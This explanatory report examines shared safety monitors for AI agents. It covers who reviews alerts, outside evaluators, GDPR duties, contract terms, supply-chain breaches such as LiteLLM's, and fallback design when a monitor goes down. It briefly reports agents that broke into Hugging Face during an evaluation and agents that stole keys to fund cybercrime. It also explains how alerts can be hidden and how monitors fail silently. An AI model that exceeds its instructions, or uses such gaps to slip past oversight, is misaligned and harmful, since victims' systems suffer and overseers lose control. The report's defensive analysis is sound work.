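Help Net Security observed in September that customers objected to the reviewer, never to review itself. Banks and law firms have their own staff who are already cleared to read confidential material.

An organisation's own reviewers also know things that outsiders may not. If the monitor flagged an agent for probing a bank's database for weaknesses, the bank's reviewer would already know that the bank had hired someone to test it that week, while Anthropic's staff would have to write to the bank and ask. The bank's reviewer can also phone the employee whose name is on the session, cancel a key in minutes and warn the client.

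The case against is that the wrongdoer may be the customer or somebody who works for it. How much this matters depends on who is behind the alert:

| Who caused the harm | Does the customer want to find out? | Likely result of self-review |
|---|---|---|
| Outside thief with a stolen key | Yes | Works well |
| Agent exceeding its instructions | Usually, unless the result would embarrass the firm | Works if the reviewer understands agents |
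| Employee | Yes, but the employee may not | Works if the alert reaches someone else |
| The customer's own management | No | Fails |

An employee who misuses the agents may also administer them and therefore receive the alerts. The firm can easily guard against this by sending each case to two departments, such as security and internal audit, so that neither can close it without the other knowing.

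Dishonest management is a harder problem, because it can dismiss true alerts as false when most alerts are false anyway. In the example with 500 tenants, an honest tenant gets about 60 alerts a month, of which on average 0.57 are true. The chance that it gets no true alerts in a given month is e^−0.57, or about 57%. More than half of honest tenants would therefore report every alert in a month as false, as a dishonest tenant would. Over a year the chance falls to about 0.1%, so a tenant that never confirms an alert eventually stands out, but a clever one would avoid this by confirming a harmless case now and then. Hiding true alerts this way becomes harder as the monitor gets better at avoiding false ones.

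Banks face a comparable conflict when they suspect a customer of laundering money, and many countries forbid them from telling the customer that they have filed a report. A Safety Case, by contrast, goes to the party that the monitor has flagged. This is right when that party is a victim, but otherwise the wrongdoers learn from the alert which sessions gave them away.

Anthropic limits the risk by offering the system only to eligible organisations, and the safeguards that act on each request still apply to a company that conceals misuse. Large banks and law firms rarely use their own accounts to build cyberweapons, so self-review is probably better for them, but it would be a poor choice for a small company that opened its account last month. An operator could start new tenants under ordinary review and let them review themselves after a year of accurate reports. An outside reviewer would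 occasionally check those reports against transcripts.

### Outside evaluators

Model developers also review themselves. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, and OpenAI held the records of what they had done. METR read agents' records from the incident, so an outsider could, unusually, check OpenAI's account against the evidence.

It could do this without asking any customer. The break-in began in an internal evaluation of unreleased models, according to The Indian Express, so the records presumably contained no customer's prompts. They may still have contained data belonging to Hugging Face and its users, because an agent's records include whatever it reads in the live systems it breaks into. Neither Hugging Face nor its users had agreed to let an evaluator see that data. An evaluator's terms of access should therefore cover victims' data as well as the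 developer's secrets.

METR and Redwood Research separately reviewed OpenAI's monitoring that summer, but spent only three weeks inside the company. An evaluator on such a short visit can confirm what is in the records it receives, but can't easily show that nothing is missing. It helps if the evaluator can search the full set of records itself, and if the developer can ask it to remove secrets, but not criticism, from its report.

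In September Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match it. OpenAI's agreements with four assessors followed in November. An embedded evaluator has an advantage over one who arrives after an incident, because it can learn what normal records look like and notice when a category of them stops arriving. But it also depends on the company for its desk, its access and perhaps its next contract, and its staff may come to see problems the way their hosts do. A fixed term that the company can't cut short would help with the dependence, and rotating staff would help keep them from adopting their hosts' views.

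None of this lets an evaluator see customers' alerts. Under the new systems, Anthropic and OpenAI can't open the transcripts behind those alerts, so they can't show them to METR either. To find out how often the monitor is wrong, an evaluator would have to ask tenants for permission and read the transcripts on their premises. It would need to read many of them. In the example above, 1,000 alerts would contain about nine true ones, from which the evaluator could conclude only that the share of true alerts was probably between 0.4% and 1.7%.

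Misses are much harder to measure by reading sessions. The monitor misses one harmful session in every two million sessions, so an evaluator reading at random would have to read about that many to find one. A better method is to stage harmful sessions in the accounts of tenants who agree to it and count how many raise an alert. The monitor's designers should not know in advance what those sessions will contain.

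## What law and contract allow a monitor to see

A tenant can let a monitor or an evaluator read its agents' transcripts, but those transcripts are also about people who gave no permission. Ms Harlow's file contains facts about her, her accountant and her former business partner, and each of them has legal protections separate from the law firm's. In this example, the firm's Dublin office handles her dispute, so EU law applies.

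### Who is responsible

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) covers information about any identifiable person and divides duties between controllers and processors. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, explains the difference in its guidance for businesses, *Data controller or data processor*. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf, following its instructions.

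When the firm's agent uses Claude to draft an email, Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), a standard part of its business contracts, makes the firm the controller and Anthropic the processor. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* similarly treats content sent through its API as data that OpenAI processes on behalf of its customers.

Safety monitoring doesn't fit these roles as neatly. Mayer Brown (2020), a law firm, explains in a note on the EDPB's draft guidelines that a processor may choose practical details, such as hardware and security measures. Only a controller may decide the "essential means": whose data to use and which data, how long to keep it, and who has access. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, both sides make decisions of this kind:

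| Decision | Who makes it | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|
| What the monitor looks for | Anthropic | Purpose |
| Which data to record | Anthropic sets the type; the customer chooses the workspaces | Essential means |
| How long to keep it | Anthropic requires 30 days | Essential means |
| Who may read it | The customer chooses the reviewers; Anthropic requires access for its software | Essential means |
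| Which cloud account holds it | The customer | Practical detail |

Anthropic may be a controller even though its staff can't open the archive, because a company can be a controller without access to the data.

Anthropic monitors partly to protect the public from its customers, and it can use what it learns to suspend them. That is hard to describe as work on the customer's behalf, which is what a processor does. The best argument for treating Anthropic as a processor is that customers accept a standard service and benefit from it. A processor may offer a ready-made service as long as the controller approves how it works. The customer firm wants to know if someone steals its access key, and it can use an older model if it dislikes the 30-day rule.

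Anthropic's addendum contains evidence for both views. It allows Anthropic to use personal data to provide the service and maintain its "quality, security, and integrity". This plainly covers a stolen key, but less clearly covers an employee asking for help with a biological weapon. The addendum also lets Anthropic keep data after the contract ends, with no time limit, when necessary "to combat harmful use of the Services". Article 28 of the GDPR requires a processor to delete or return the data when the service ends, unless EU or national law requires it to keep a copy. A company that keeps data for its own efforts against misuse therefore looks more like a controller.

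Whether a company is a controller or a processor depends on who really makes the decisions, not on the label in the contract. Fox Rothschild's *EDPB Controller-Processor Guidelines* summarises guidance from a German state that requires contracts to reflect this. The same company can be a controller for some work and a processor for other work. Anthropic is therefore probably a processor when it runs the model, and at least partly a controller when it decides what counts as misuse and whom to suspend. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI, which uses its safety signals to decide on enforcement. No EU court seems to have ruled on a monitor of this kind.

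Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that unlawfully decides the purposes and means of processing counts as the controller for that processing. The European Data Protection Board adds that regulators may sanction a processor for going beyond the controller's instructions.

The firm and Anthropic could also be joint controllers, which means they decide together why and how personal data is processed. National Law Review reports that the EDPB's draft guidelines incorporated court judgments that expanded the concept of joint control. In one of them, from 2018, the EU's Court of Justice held that a German education company was jointly responsible with Facebook for data about visitors to its Facebook page, although the company received only anonymous statistics. A developer that receives only an alert could be in a similar position. Joint controllers have to agree who does what, but Ms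 Harlow could exercise her rights against either.

If Anthropic is only a processor, the firm must justify the monitoring and tell her about it. If Anthropic is a controller, it needs its own legal ground and has its own duty to inform her, though it may not know who she is.

### A legal ground for monitoring

Operators can't realistically ask everyone in a trace for consent, since an agent that searches one mailbox may come across hundreds of strangers. A private operator would more likely rely on legitimate interests, one of the legal grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR. The operator must have a genuine interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

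The first condition is easy to meet, because the GDPR's preamble recognises network security as a legitimate interest. Necessity is harder to show. A regulator could ask for evidence that keeping records for 30 days catches more attacks than keeping them for a week. The GDPR also limits personal data to what the purpose requires (data minimisation), so a regulator could ask why the monitor needs every attachment.

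The balance of interests depends partly on what people expect. Ms Harlow would probably expect her lawyers to scan their systems for intruders. She would be more surprised to learn that an AI company's software reads her file to check whether her lawyers are building malware. The four questions for judging what a monitor should see would help here too.

Purpose limitation applies even when the operator has a legal ground. The GDPR requires organisations to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars later uses incompatible with them. The firm collected Ms Harlow's bank statements to represent her. Checking them for signs of a break-in is probably compatible, since protecting a client's file is part of handling it. Using them to train a detector that the operator sells to other firms would be much harder to defend.

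Health data is one of the GDPR's "special categories", so an organisation relying on legitimate interests to process it needs a further legal condition. Anthropic's standard addendum has "None" in the field for special categories. An EU hospital that sends patients' notes, or a law firm that sends a client's file containing a medical report, would be sending data listed as absent in its contract, and should have that entry corrected first.

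### When coded data stops being personal data

An operator could avoid many of these duties if what it received were not personal data. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on when pseudonymisation, which replaces people's names with codes, means that the recipient does not hold personal data.

The case began when the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It sent some of the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form. Several commenters complained that the SRB hadn't told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them. A lower court, the General Court, annulled the EDPS's decision in 2023.

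The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) set that ruling aside and sent the case back. It made three findings that matter for monitoring:

1. **Opinions are about the people who hold them.** The EDPS didn't need to analyse the purpose or effects of the comments to conclude that they related to their authors.
2. **The same data can be personal for one party and not for another.** The SRB could match the codes to names. If Deloitte really could not, the comments might not have been personal data in its hands.
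3. **The duty to inform depends on the party that collected the data.** The SRB had to name Deloitte as a recipient whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

Data Protection Report's *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (2025) explains that, for the second finding, the court considered all the means anyone would be "reasonably likely" to use to identify a person. PPC Land's *Court clarifies personal data definition in pseudonymized transfers* quotes the judgment as excluding means that in reality carry only an "insignificant" risk of identification, for example because the law forbids it. An operator's promise not to identify people is weaker than a legal ban, so the operator should also lack the means to do so.

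The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data* describes that regulation as very closely modelled on the GDPR. Applied to a shared monitor, the ruling would probably work like this:

| What the operator receives | Is it personal data for the operator? |
|---|---|
| A full trace that only software reads | Yes, because it names people |
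| A trace after a redaction filter | Usually, because the filter misses names and the story may identify someone |
| Keyed codes in place of addresses, without the key | Perhaps not, if nothing else in the record identifies the person |
| A category and severity, from a tenant with 5,000 users | Probably not |
| The same alert, from an account that one known person uses | Yes |

The table's first row matters most for Anthropic and OpenAI. Their staff may receive only an alert, but their software has to read the whole record first, including the names. The ruling therefore helps with what the companies receive after the scan but does little for the scan itself. It also leaves unclear whether a processor can rely on its own inability to identify people when its controller can identify them.

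Under the third finding, if the firm plans to send Ms Harlow's data to a monitoring vendor, it should tell her so when it collects the data, even if a filter on its own machines will remove her name first. The firm can't pass this task to the operator.

### The people in the traces

The trace also contains information about the paralegal. Her instructions show when she works and what she asks for, and any opinion she expresses about a client counts as her personal data under the first finding. Before the firm turns the monitor on, it should tell staff which of their prompts the software reads, what it looks for, who receives the alerts and whether an alert can lead to discipline. If the firm later wants to use security alerts to measure how hard people work, it would have to justify that new purpose separately.

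Some European employers also have a works council, elected by employees to represent them. Its powers over monitoring software depend on national law, so a company with offices in several countries may have to reach several agreements about the same product. It makes sense to approach the council before signing the contract, while the company can still change the settings or choose another supplier.

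People outside the firm are harder to inform. Jo Marsh has no contract with the AI company and may not know that the firm uses agents. If she asks Anthropic for her data, its addendum commits it to forwarding her request to the firm promptly. But if the firm can't read its own Enterprise Frontier Safeguards archive, it would hold her data and owe her an answer without being able to look at the data. In the addendum, Anthropic also promises "reasonable and timely assistance" with such requests, and a tenant should ask what help Anthropic could give with an archive that its own staff can't open either.

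US laws on wiretapping and stored communications are also a concern, because agents read other people's messages. A monitor that checks an email while the agent is handling it may raise different questions from one that scans an archive the next day. A tenant with US correspondents should get advice on both. Its staff policy and its contract with the operator can't give consent on behalf of an outsider who has agreed to neither.

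### The tenant's own duties of secrecy

Data protection law covers information about people, but many of the secrets in a trace belong to companies. A spreadsheet with the price and timetable of a merger may not name anyone. Anthropic's addendum distinguishes between "Customer Data", which is everything the customer submits, and "Customer Personal Data". The security measures and the deletion clause cover both. The limits on how data may be used, the rules on further suppliers and the promise to report a breach within 48 hours cover only Customer Personal Data. If an intruder copied the merger spreadsheet, the addendum wouldn't oblige Anthropic to tell the bank. Other parts of the contract may require this, and a bank should check that they do.

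**Legal privilege** protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients. A law firm's main worry is that letting an outsider read them could weaken that protection. It isn't clear whether automated scanning counts as reading by an outsider, and the answer may differ between countries. A firm can reduce the risk by encrypting the records with its own key and letting only its own lawyers review alerts. It can also tell clients about the monitor when they hire the firm. If a client such as Ms Harlow objects, the firm could handle her file without the models that require monitoring.

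**Inside information** is information about a company that would move its share price if it became public. A bank has to control who learns about a planned takeover, and a reviewer at an AI company would be one more person who knows. Other companies share this concern. CX Today reports that Anthropic's retention rule led companies such as Microsoft to restrict their staff's use of the models.

**Health data** has its own rules in many countries. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that rules for health and financial records make it awkward for companies to approve storage by a provider. Storing the data in the customer's own account partly solves this problem, though not yet for US health providers that use Anthropic's HIPAA mode.

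**Banks' technology suppliers** come under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). A bank that depends on a supplier needs to be able to inspect it, but Anthropic's standard terms give only a narrow right to do so. A customer may audit Anthropic once every 12 months, at the customer's expense and with the details agreed by both sides. It can audit again sooner if there are signs that the terms have been breached, or if a regulator that enforces data protection law requires it. The exception for regulators doesn't seem to cover a banking regulator. A bank should ask for wording that covers its own regulator, and for the same right to audit the cloud company where that company runs the scan.

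### What someone must keep or hand over

A tenant can't override a legal duty by contract. Anthropic's addendum limits the company to the customer's instructions "unless required by applicable law", and any operator would need a similar exception. The clearest example is the US legal requirement to report suspected child abuse images, which is an exception even to zero data retention.

Court orders can affect far more data. In the New York Times' copyright case, a US court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve logs, and OpenAI also had to produce 20 million chats. Most of the people who wrote those chats had nothing to do with the dispute. While a preservation order lasts, a company has to keep records it would normally delete.

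Storing records with the tenant shifts much of the exposure to such an order from the operator to the tenant. An operator without a readable copy has little to hand over beyond its alerts, but the tenant has a 30-day archive of its agents' work, which its opponents in court may want. If Ms Harlow sued her lawyers over the misdirected email, she could ask the court to make them preserve the archive, including the agent's reasoning. The firm's lawyers should decide in advance who can stop automatic deletion when a dispute begins, and how to do so without keeping every other client's records.

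The EU's AI Act includes duties to keep logs and report serious incidents, and some US states have passed their own incident-reporting laws. The EU postponed some of the Act's dates in 2026, so companies should check which duties already apply to them. A monitor's 30-day archive may not satisfy a logging duty, because Anthropic designed it to detect misuse and the tenant may be unable to read it.

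Incident reports also need facts that may be split between the parties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments. But under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI has only the alert unless the customer shares more. The customer knows what its agent did but may not know that the same thing happened at other companies. A contract should therefore require each side to give the other what it needs for legally required reports, with a deadline short enough to be useful.

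### Where the data may go

The GDPR restricts sending personal data to countries outside the EU. Companies often rely on standard contractual clauses, which are approved by the European Commission and bind the recipient to European standards. Anthropic's addendum includes these clauses, specifies Irish law and courts for disputes, and adds separate terms for the UK and Switzerland. Anthropic also promises to provide information for a transfer impact assessment, in which the customer considers whether the destination's laws would undermine the clauses.

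The clauses come in different versions for different roles, and Anthropic's addendum uses only the two in which the recipient is a processor. If Anthropic is a controller for some of its safety work, those versions don't fit that work, and the customer's transfer paperwork has a gap.

European regulators treat access from abroad as a transfer, so a scan run in the United States would count as a transfer out of the EU even if the archive stayed in Dublin. CX Today advises buyers to distinguish how long data is kept from where it is kept, and to ask which jurisdictions can access the underlying infrastructure. For a monitor, buyers should ask separately about the archive, the machine that runs the scan and the system that receives the alerts, because these may be in three different countries.

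Foreign governments may also demand records. A customer-managed key helps if the operator has no readable copy and no way to make one. It helps less while the operator's software has permission to decrypt, because an authority might try to order the operator to use that permission. Whether it could do so would depend on that country's law. A tenant worried about this should ask the operator to redirect demands to the tenant, give notice of them unless the law forbids it, and challenge any that look unlawful. Sealed hardware would give better protection than these promises, because the operator couldn't easily comply with a demand even if it wanted to.

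### What to put in the contract

Anthropic's standard addendum is a useful starting point because it is public and fairly detailed. It took effect in February 2025, however, well before the 30-day rule or Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, so it wasn't written with stored safety archives in mind. A tenant of any shared monitor could go through the same points:

| Term | Anthropic's standard addendum | What a tenant should ask for |
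|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Providing and maintaining the service, including its security | A list of the harms the monitor looks for, and notice of additions |
| Combining tenants' data | Not allowed for personal data, except where data protection law permits | A plain statement of whether the monitor compares tenants, and what it compares |
| Training | No separate clause | No training of models, classifiers or monitors without written permission |
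| Retention | Length of the contract | A period for each kind of record, including flagged ones |
| Further suppliers | Notice, then 15 days to object; silence counts as consent | Longer notice, and a right to leave if the objection fails |
| Audit | Once in 12 months, at the customer's expense | Access for the tenant's own regulator, and tests of the monitor itself |
| Deletion | Within 30 days of the contract's end, with an exception for combating harmful use | A final date for excepted records, and confirmation that they are gone |

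The training clause should name classifiers and monitors, to prevent arguments about what counts as training. Anthropic says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and OpenAI promises not to use enterprise data to train its models unless the customer opts in. But a customer may take "training" to mean building the next chatbot, while an operator may regard improving a misuse detector as maintaining the service's security.

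How long a provider keeps data depends on the features used as well as the model. Business Standard found that Google may store queries based on a customer's prompts for up to three days when a model uses Google Search, and keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days when it uses Google Maps. A tenant that negotiates a strict retention limit for the monitor could lose that protection when one of its agents looks up an address. The contract should list the features that the tenant's agents use, and the tenant should turn off the rest.

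Fifteen days is a short time to object to a new supplier, because the firm may need to find out what the supplier does, ask clients whose own contracts restrict outsiders, and write a reasoned objection. If it does object, the addendum commits both sides only to work in good faith towards a solution. A small firm has little power to change such terms, but a group of tenants with the same regulator might manage it by acting together, as the US banks did when they advised Anthropic on its safeguards.

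Special terms also need to go in the right document, because under Anthropic's standard terms the addendum prevails over the rest of the agreement if they conflict, and the standard contractual clauses prevail over both. If the firm's main contract promises that Anthropic will keep no flagged records, Anthropic could still argue that the addendum prevails, and the addendum allows retention to combat harmful use. It would be safer for the firm to have the promise written into the addendum, with a sentence stating that it replaces that exception.

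## What happens when the shared service fails or is breached

A contract can require an operator to protect its tenants' records and report a theft, but it can't undo the theft. The records contain passwords, program code and unannounced plans, so one break-in could expose hundreds of organisations. Some operators can also stop their tenants' agents, so one fault could halt work at all of those tenants at once.

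A shared monitoring service can be safer for each tenant even though one breach can expose them all. Suppose 500 firms each run their own monitor, with a 1% chance of a break-in each year. On average, five firms a year lose their records. If they share an operator with better security and a 0.2% chance of a break-in, the average falls to one firm a year, but all 500 lose their records together about once in 500 years. Each firm is safer, but the public may not be, because a hospital can't send patients to its neighbour if both are in trouble. The 0.2% may also be optimistic, since storing so many firms' records in one place attracts more skilled attackers.

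Some attackers already search for systems that hold access keys. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports Amazon's account of a campaign that began on 3 October 2026. The attackers' agents searched the internet for exposed AI applications, took their access keys and used the stolen keys to pay for more searching.

### Breaches in 2026

Running separate copies of the same software doesn't remove the shared risk, as users of LiteLLM found in October. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that passes a company's requests to models from many developers. It isn't a safety monitor, but it stores the company's access keys and can log what agents send and receive. The attack went like this:

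1. In May the company behind LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. It removed the file but never revoked the key, as Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*.
2. In October an attacker used the key to get in. LiteLLM's first account was that the attacker then took engineers' GitHub tokens from the tool's logs. Claude Code sometimes includes such a token in a response, so a log of responses can contain one.
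3. The attacker used one engineer's account to change the release process, a second to approve the release and a third to delete the records of it, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).
4. On 21 October the attacker released a version that stole credentials. It stayed on the main Python download site for 1 hour and 44 minutes, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads.
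5. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying out stolen Amazon logins.

LiteLLM at first suspected a software flaw. Two days later, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traced the attack to the key. If the first account of the logs is right, a credential in an agent's trace helped an attacker reach thousands of other organisations.

It was LiteLLM's second breach of the year. The first, in March, probably began with Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had already compromised, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*. Researchers later linked a 153 GB archive of data stolen in the March breach to 2,488 corporate domains. Security tools and monitors make good targets because they run where the valuable credentials are.

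Companies that run models for others have also lost data. Between July and November, the security company Dragos sent them nearly two million prompts containing fake secrets and watched for anyone using them. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports evidence that three or more providers were compromised. Real customers' requests passed through the same systems, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

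Many of the prompts went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to whichever provider suits the customer. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter announced that it had removed three unnamed providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 connections to models, some as a precaution. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems.

ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* summarises disclosures from three companies that lost control of data. At Together AI, a coding agent exposed a credential, and an outsider used it to download stored prompt samples from June and July. At Novita, faulty settings sent some requests to another company for more than five months. At Phala, which also sells sealed hardware with attestation, an attacker took over a server and obtained credentials from it. ENTER.CO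 doesn't report whether that server was sealed, so the incident doesn't prove that attestation failed.

In October, intruders escaped from the build system of Railway, a cloud hosting company, copied its source code and found a second flaw that let them decrypt customers' stored secrets. Under30CEO's *API Key Security Lessons From Railway's $740K AI Bill* reports Railway's estimates of up to 100,000 exposed workspaces and about $740,000 of unauthorised AI use. The operator of a shared monitor has the same weakness if it can decrypt its tenants' records in normal use.

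### Three earlier cases

In August 2025 attackers used access tokens stolen from Drift, a sales chatbot owned by Salesloft, to copy customer records that other companies kept in Salesforce. Each company had already given Drift permission to read its data, so the attackers didn't have to break into the companies one by one. Google's researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations may have been affected. The attackers then searched the records for passwords and cloud keys. Cloudflare, one of the victims, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them.

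The breach at Mixpanel in November 2025 was milder. Mixpanel analysed how people used OpenAI's website for API customers, and the thief got users' names, email addresses and browser details, but no prompts or keys. Those details can still help someone write convincing phishing emails. A tenant should therefore find out which suppliers receive its alerts and account details, even if none of them handles traces.

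In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty detection file to its security software, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. No attacker was involved. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines had to be repaired by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. An operator that can stop agents could cause similar disruption with a rule that wrongly flags ordinary payments as theft.

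### When the monitor goes silent

A tenant can't infer from a lack of alerts that the monitor is down. In the earlier example of 500 tenants, each tenant gets about two alerts a day, nearly all false. Even when the monitor is working, the chance that a tenant gets no alerts on a given day is e^−2, or about 14%, so this would happen roughly once a week.

The operator's server could answer every request while the monitor classifies everything as harmless, so checking that the server responds isn't enough either. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* describes similar failures, in which a model provider returns a valid reply with worse content and the gateway logs a success. A better check is to send the monitor an invented harmful trace every few minutes and confirm that the alert comes back.

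If the alert doesn't come back, the agents can stop, carry on unwatched or continue with reduced rights. It is tempting to let them carry on because most work is harmless. Suppose a manufacturer's agents queue payments for an hour, so that an alert can still stop a bad one. The average payment is £8,000, holding one back for the afternoon costs £2 in staff time, and one payment in 10,000 is a fraud that the monitor would have caught. The expected loss from paying unwatched is

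£8,000 × 1/10,000 = £0.80

The calculation that paying is cheaper than waiting assumes that fraud is no more common during an outage than at other times. An attacker who can knock the monitor offline will send the false invoice while it is down. If the chance that a payment is fraudulent is then one in 20, the expected loss is £400 a payment. Paying and waiting cost the same when that chance is one in 4,000, and during an unexplained outage the firm can't be confident that the risk is lower than that.

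Stopping everything has its own cost, because it turns every outage at the operator into an outage for all its tenants and gives vandals a way to cause one. For most agents, the best answer is to continue with reduced rights:

| Action | While the monitor is down | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a contract the agent already has | Carry on and save the trace | The monitor can read it later |
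| Drafting an email or preparing a payment | Carry on, but hold the result | Nothing has left the firm |
| Sending a client's file, paying, deleting data or changing access rights | Stop, or ask a person | Often impossible to undo |
| Reading web pages from strangers | Stop if the agent also holds secrets and can send messages | A planted instruction could take it over unnoticed |
| Passing urgent test results to doctors | Continue with that task alone and warn staff | Stopping could harm a patient |

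If the system that saves traces is also down, the agents should stop sooner, because nobody could check their work afterwards. But an agent shouldn't stop halfway through a payment. If it has paid a supplier but not recorded the payment, it may pay again when it restarts, so it should finish the record and start nothing new before it stops.

The agent shouldn't decide for itself what to do when the monitor fails. The software that carries out its tool calls can require a signed permit from the monitor for each risky action, and each permit can expire after five minutes. If the monitor fails, the existing permits expire and the risky tools stop working, while the other tools keep working.

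A monitor's permit check could fail silently, so the tenant should occasionally switch off the monitor for a test agent and see what the agent can still do. A login failed this way at METR, the outside evaluator. In March 2026 a thief stole a key from METR and ran up $600,000 of AI use over three weeks, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. The key was in an application that METR believed was behind a login, but a fault had silently turned the login off and left the application open to everyone.

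### Limiting the damage

**Read-only access** stops an intruder at the operator from changing a tenant's files or commanding its agents, but it doesn't prevent theft, as the Drift case showed. The restriction may also fail. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* describes a flaw, since fixed, that let people with read-only accounts take over the whole gateway. Read-only access also means the operator can't stop a dangerous agent directly. The operator can send a stop request, which the tenant's own software checks and carries out. That software could require a person's approval before stopping more than, say, a tenth of the fleet.

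**Cells** are groups of tenants, each group with its own machines, keys and staff logins. If an operator divides 500 tenants into ten equal cells, an intruder who gets into one can reach 50 tenants. The operator can still share malicious web addresses between cells without sharing traces. But cells don't protect tenants from a fault in something the cells share, such as the release process that LiteLLM's attacker took over.

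Updates should therefore reach one cell at a time. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1% of those computers and waited two hours, it would have crashed about 85,000 of them instead of 8.5 million. Waiting conflicts with the need to send urgent detection rules quickly, but the file crashed computers as soon as they loaded it, so even a 15-minute trial would have revealed the fault.

Short retention helps most against a quick theft. An intruder who finds R days of records and stays for D days gets R + D days of data. An intruder who stays for one day gets 31 days of data with 30-day retention and eight with seven-day retention. If the intruder stays for 60 days, the figures are 90 and 67, a proportionally much smaller saving. Retention limits also don't help if someone copies each request as it arrives. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that HD Moore,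 who led the Dragos study, found signs of this at one provider, where the stolen requests included some that the provider had rejected before any model ran.

Credentials in traces should expire even sooner than the traces themselves. The LiteLLM attacker took hours to try the stolen credentials, so any that lasted only one hour would probably have been useless by then.

A tenant that can **withdraw the operator's access** itself can act before the operator has worked out what happened. *Revoke OAuth access for your organization*, from the software build and testing company Buildkite, describes how a customer's administrators can cut off connected tools without contacting support. The tools stop working until people authorise them again, but other credentials, including agent tokens and open browser sessions, keep working. A tenant should therefore list everything that gives the operator access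 and practise withdrawing all of it, though this won't recover anything an intruder has already copied.

**A local fallback monitor** can run on the tenant's own machines while the main one is down. It needn't be as good. A few fixed rules, such as "no payments to new accounts" and "no attachments to new addresses", would cover many of the risky actions in the table, and a small language model could check the rest. But the fallback must not depend on whatever has failed. Tech Trenches notes that when a fault hit one of Amazon's US regions in October 2025, companies with both their main system and their backup there lost both. Buying from several companies doesn't fully solve this, since ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September 2026.

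### Checking the operator

Most tenants will begin with an independent audit report, which for technology suppliers is usually a SOC 2. An accounting firm gives its opinion on the supplier's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period, often six to 12 months. The auditor tests samples and relies on the supplier's description of what is in scope. The report may leave out the supplier's own cloud provider and any product launched after the period ended. It doesn't measure whether a monitor catches harmful agents.

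Controls can also change between audits. According to Tech Trenches, LiteLLM loosened a release check in the week of the attack so that it could release more often. An audit report covering the previous year wouldn't have included that change, so tenants should ask the operator to tell them when it relaxes a control.

A tenant can test some promises for itself by planting marker records, false records that nobody should ever use. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* describes the Dragos study, in which each prompt contained a one-time web link, a fake login and a real key to an empty Amazon account. Moore's team sent each secret to one provider in one request, so any use of it revealed which route had leaked. The team also sent identical requests through different resellers to find out which ones were passing on the data.

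The markers revealed broken privacy promises as well as theft. UA.News reports that systems at one Chinese AI laboratory opened planted links from more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October. The share was about two thirds for requests marked as "no data collection" or zero retention. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* cautions that the study doesn't show that every provider leaks.

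The law firm could put a different fake key in each place it wants to test, such as an agent's request, the stored archive and a file sent to the operator's support staff. If someone tried one, the firm would know where to look. A single marker isn't enough, because a thief may never get round to trying it. If a thief tries each stolen key with probability q, the chance that at least one of n markers gives the theft away is

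1 − (1 − q)^n

If each marker has a 2% chance of catching the thief (q = 2%), ten markers catch the thief 18% of the time and 100 markers 87% of the time. The absence of an alert is therefore weak evidence that nobody has read the records, and a thief who wants merger plans may not try any keys.

Markers can also raise false alarms. A monitor may open a link to see whether it is malicious, and some security scanners test whether a leaked key still works. Before accusing anyone, the firm should ask whether the operator's software does either.

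Leaks to other tenants need a different test, since another tenant may receive a marker and never use it. The firm can open a second account under another name and check whether a false record planted in one account appears in the other. The two accounts may be in different cells, though, so the firm should also ask the operator for the results of its own isolation tests.

Under the GDPR, a processor must tell the controller about a personal data breach "without undue delay", and the controller then normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator. Anthropic's standard addendum allows 48 hours for the processor to tell the controller. That is quick compared with the Mixpanel breach, where OpenAI received the affected data 16 days after Mixpanel detected the intrusion, but slow for a stolen password. A tenant should ask for notice of suspected credential theft within an hour or two, by phone, to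 someone who can cancel the credentials even at night.

Deadlines start only when the operator knows about the breach. Under30CEO reports that all three compromised providers in the Dragos study were unaware they had been breached until Dragos told them. A contract should therefore let tenants plant markers and require the operator to investigate when one is found in use.
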